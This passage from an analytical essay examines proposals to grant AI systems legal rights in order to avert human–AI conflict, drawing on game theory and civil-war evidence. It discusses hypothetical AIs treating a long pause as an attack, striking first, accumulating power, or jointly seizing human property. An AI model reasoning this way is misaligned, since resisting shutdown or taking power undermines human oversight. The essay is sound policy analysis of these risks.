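No court could enforce an agreement between humans and an AI not to destroy each other, because whichever side won a conflict could destroy the court too. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on small contracts that courts can enforce. Court enforcement protects an AI from a customer who refuses to pay, but not from a legislature that repeals its right to sue.

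*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) points out that states create corporations and have some discretion to dissolve them, and that governments may also restrict property rights. It suggests that when survival is at stake, the rights of a natural person, the legal category that covers human beings, may be the only ones that reliably produce cooperation. Alexander and Simon don't think any current AI qualifies as a natural person.

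Alexander and Simon mainly aim to answer critics of AI rights such as Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who worry that such rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. They argue that pausing an AI doesn't end its existence if its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and current state are saved. The law could therefore allow a pause after a fair procedure, much as it allows quarantine. This may not satisfy an AI that cares about achieving something rather than about existing. For example, Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers, and it would find none while in storage. In Salib and Goldstein's game, a long enough pause would count as an attack.

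Constraining institutions, such as independent courts and civil liberties, made civil war less likely. Of the findings on human conflict, this is the closest match to private-law rights, which also protect people without giving their leaders a share of power. But these institutions are usually found in countries with free elections, so the finding doesn't show that courts would work as well for a group that can't vote. The first judgment that made a powerful company or ministry pay an AI would also be better evidence of the courts' independence than a statute granting AI rights.

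Salib and Goldstein make no firm prediction about whether AI systems also need political rights. They note that foreign companies and immigrants can enforce contracts without being able to vote, and that few governments tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless. But these groups often have a home government to complain to, and many can leave, while the Alaskans in Assadi's example have two senators to represent them.

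Salib and Goldstein also give an example of what can happen to owners without such protection. Portugal's Inquisition concentrated on wealthy Jewish merchants because it could seize their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese, as Assadi's theory predicts, but the damage to commerce didn't stop the seizures.

Political rights might make an AI's property more secure, just as extending the vote may have made promises of redistribution more believable. But groups inside government are better placed to stage a coup. The human evidence therefore gives some reason to doubt that private rights are enough, but it doesn't show that political rights for AI would be safer.

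### If the AI grows stronger

Settlements can break down when one side grows stronger or weaker but its share stays the same. Salib and Goldstein think this is a serious problem for a right not to be deleted, because humans would be tempted to attack before AI systems became too strong. They argue that trade avoids the problem because both sides gain from it.

The proponents' own payoffs suggest that a rights-based bargain prevents conflict only if the shift in power is far enough away. Suppose humans expect that the AI will eventually become able to defeat them and will do so. Even if they keep what they earned until then and don't discount the future, they do better to attack now unless they expect at least 1,667 trades first. At one trade a day, that is about four and a half years. An AI that understood this would expect an early attack and have a reason to strike first.

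Private-law rights could also speed up the shift, because an AI could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would forbid such spending and require AI systems to report how they use their computing power. They also suggest that humans prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips, so that a takeover would destroy much of what the AI wanted. These measures resemble the buffer zones and other provisions that were associated with longer peace after civil wars. They work only while humans can detect violations and carry out their threats.

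*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes going further than private-law rights. Deleting an AI would be a crime, and each AI would have inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing resources it needs. Sekatskaya asks why an AI should stay loyal once it has these protections. Part of her answer is that there would be many AI systems, and the others would join humans in stopping any one that tried to take over, because it would threaten them too.

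This gives AI systems the role that outside guarantors have played in civil wars, where settlements with a guarantor have lasted longer. AI systems could plausibly play that role against a single rebel that threatens everyone. But most peacekeepers gain little if one side seizes the other's property, whereas a coalition of AI systems could take what humans own and divide it among themselves. The guarantee would then depend on Assadi's claim that each system would fear becoming the next target.
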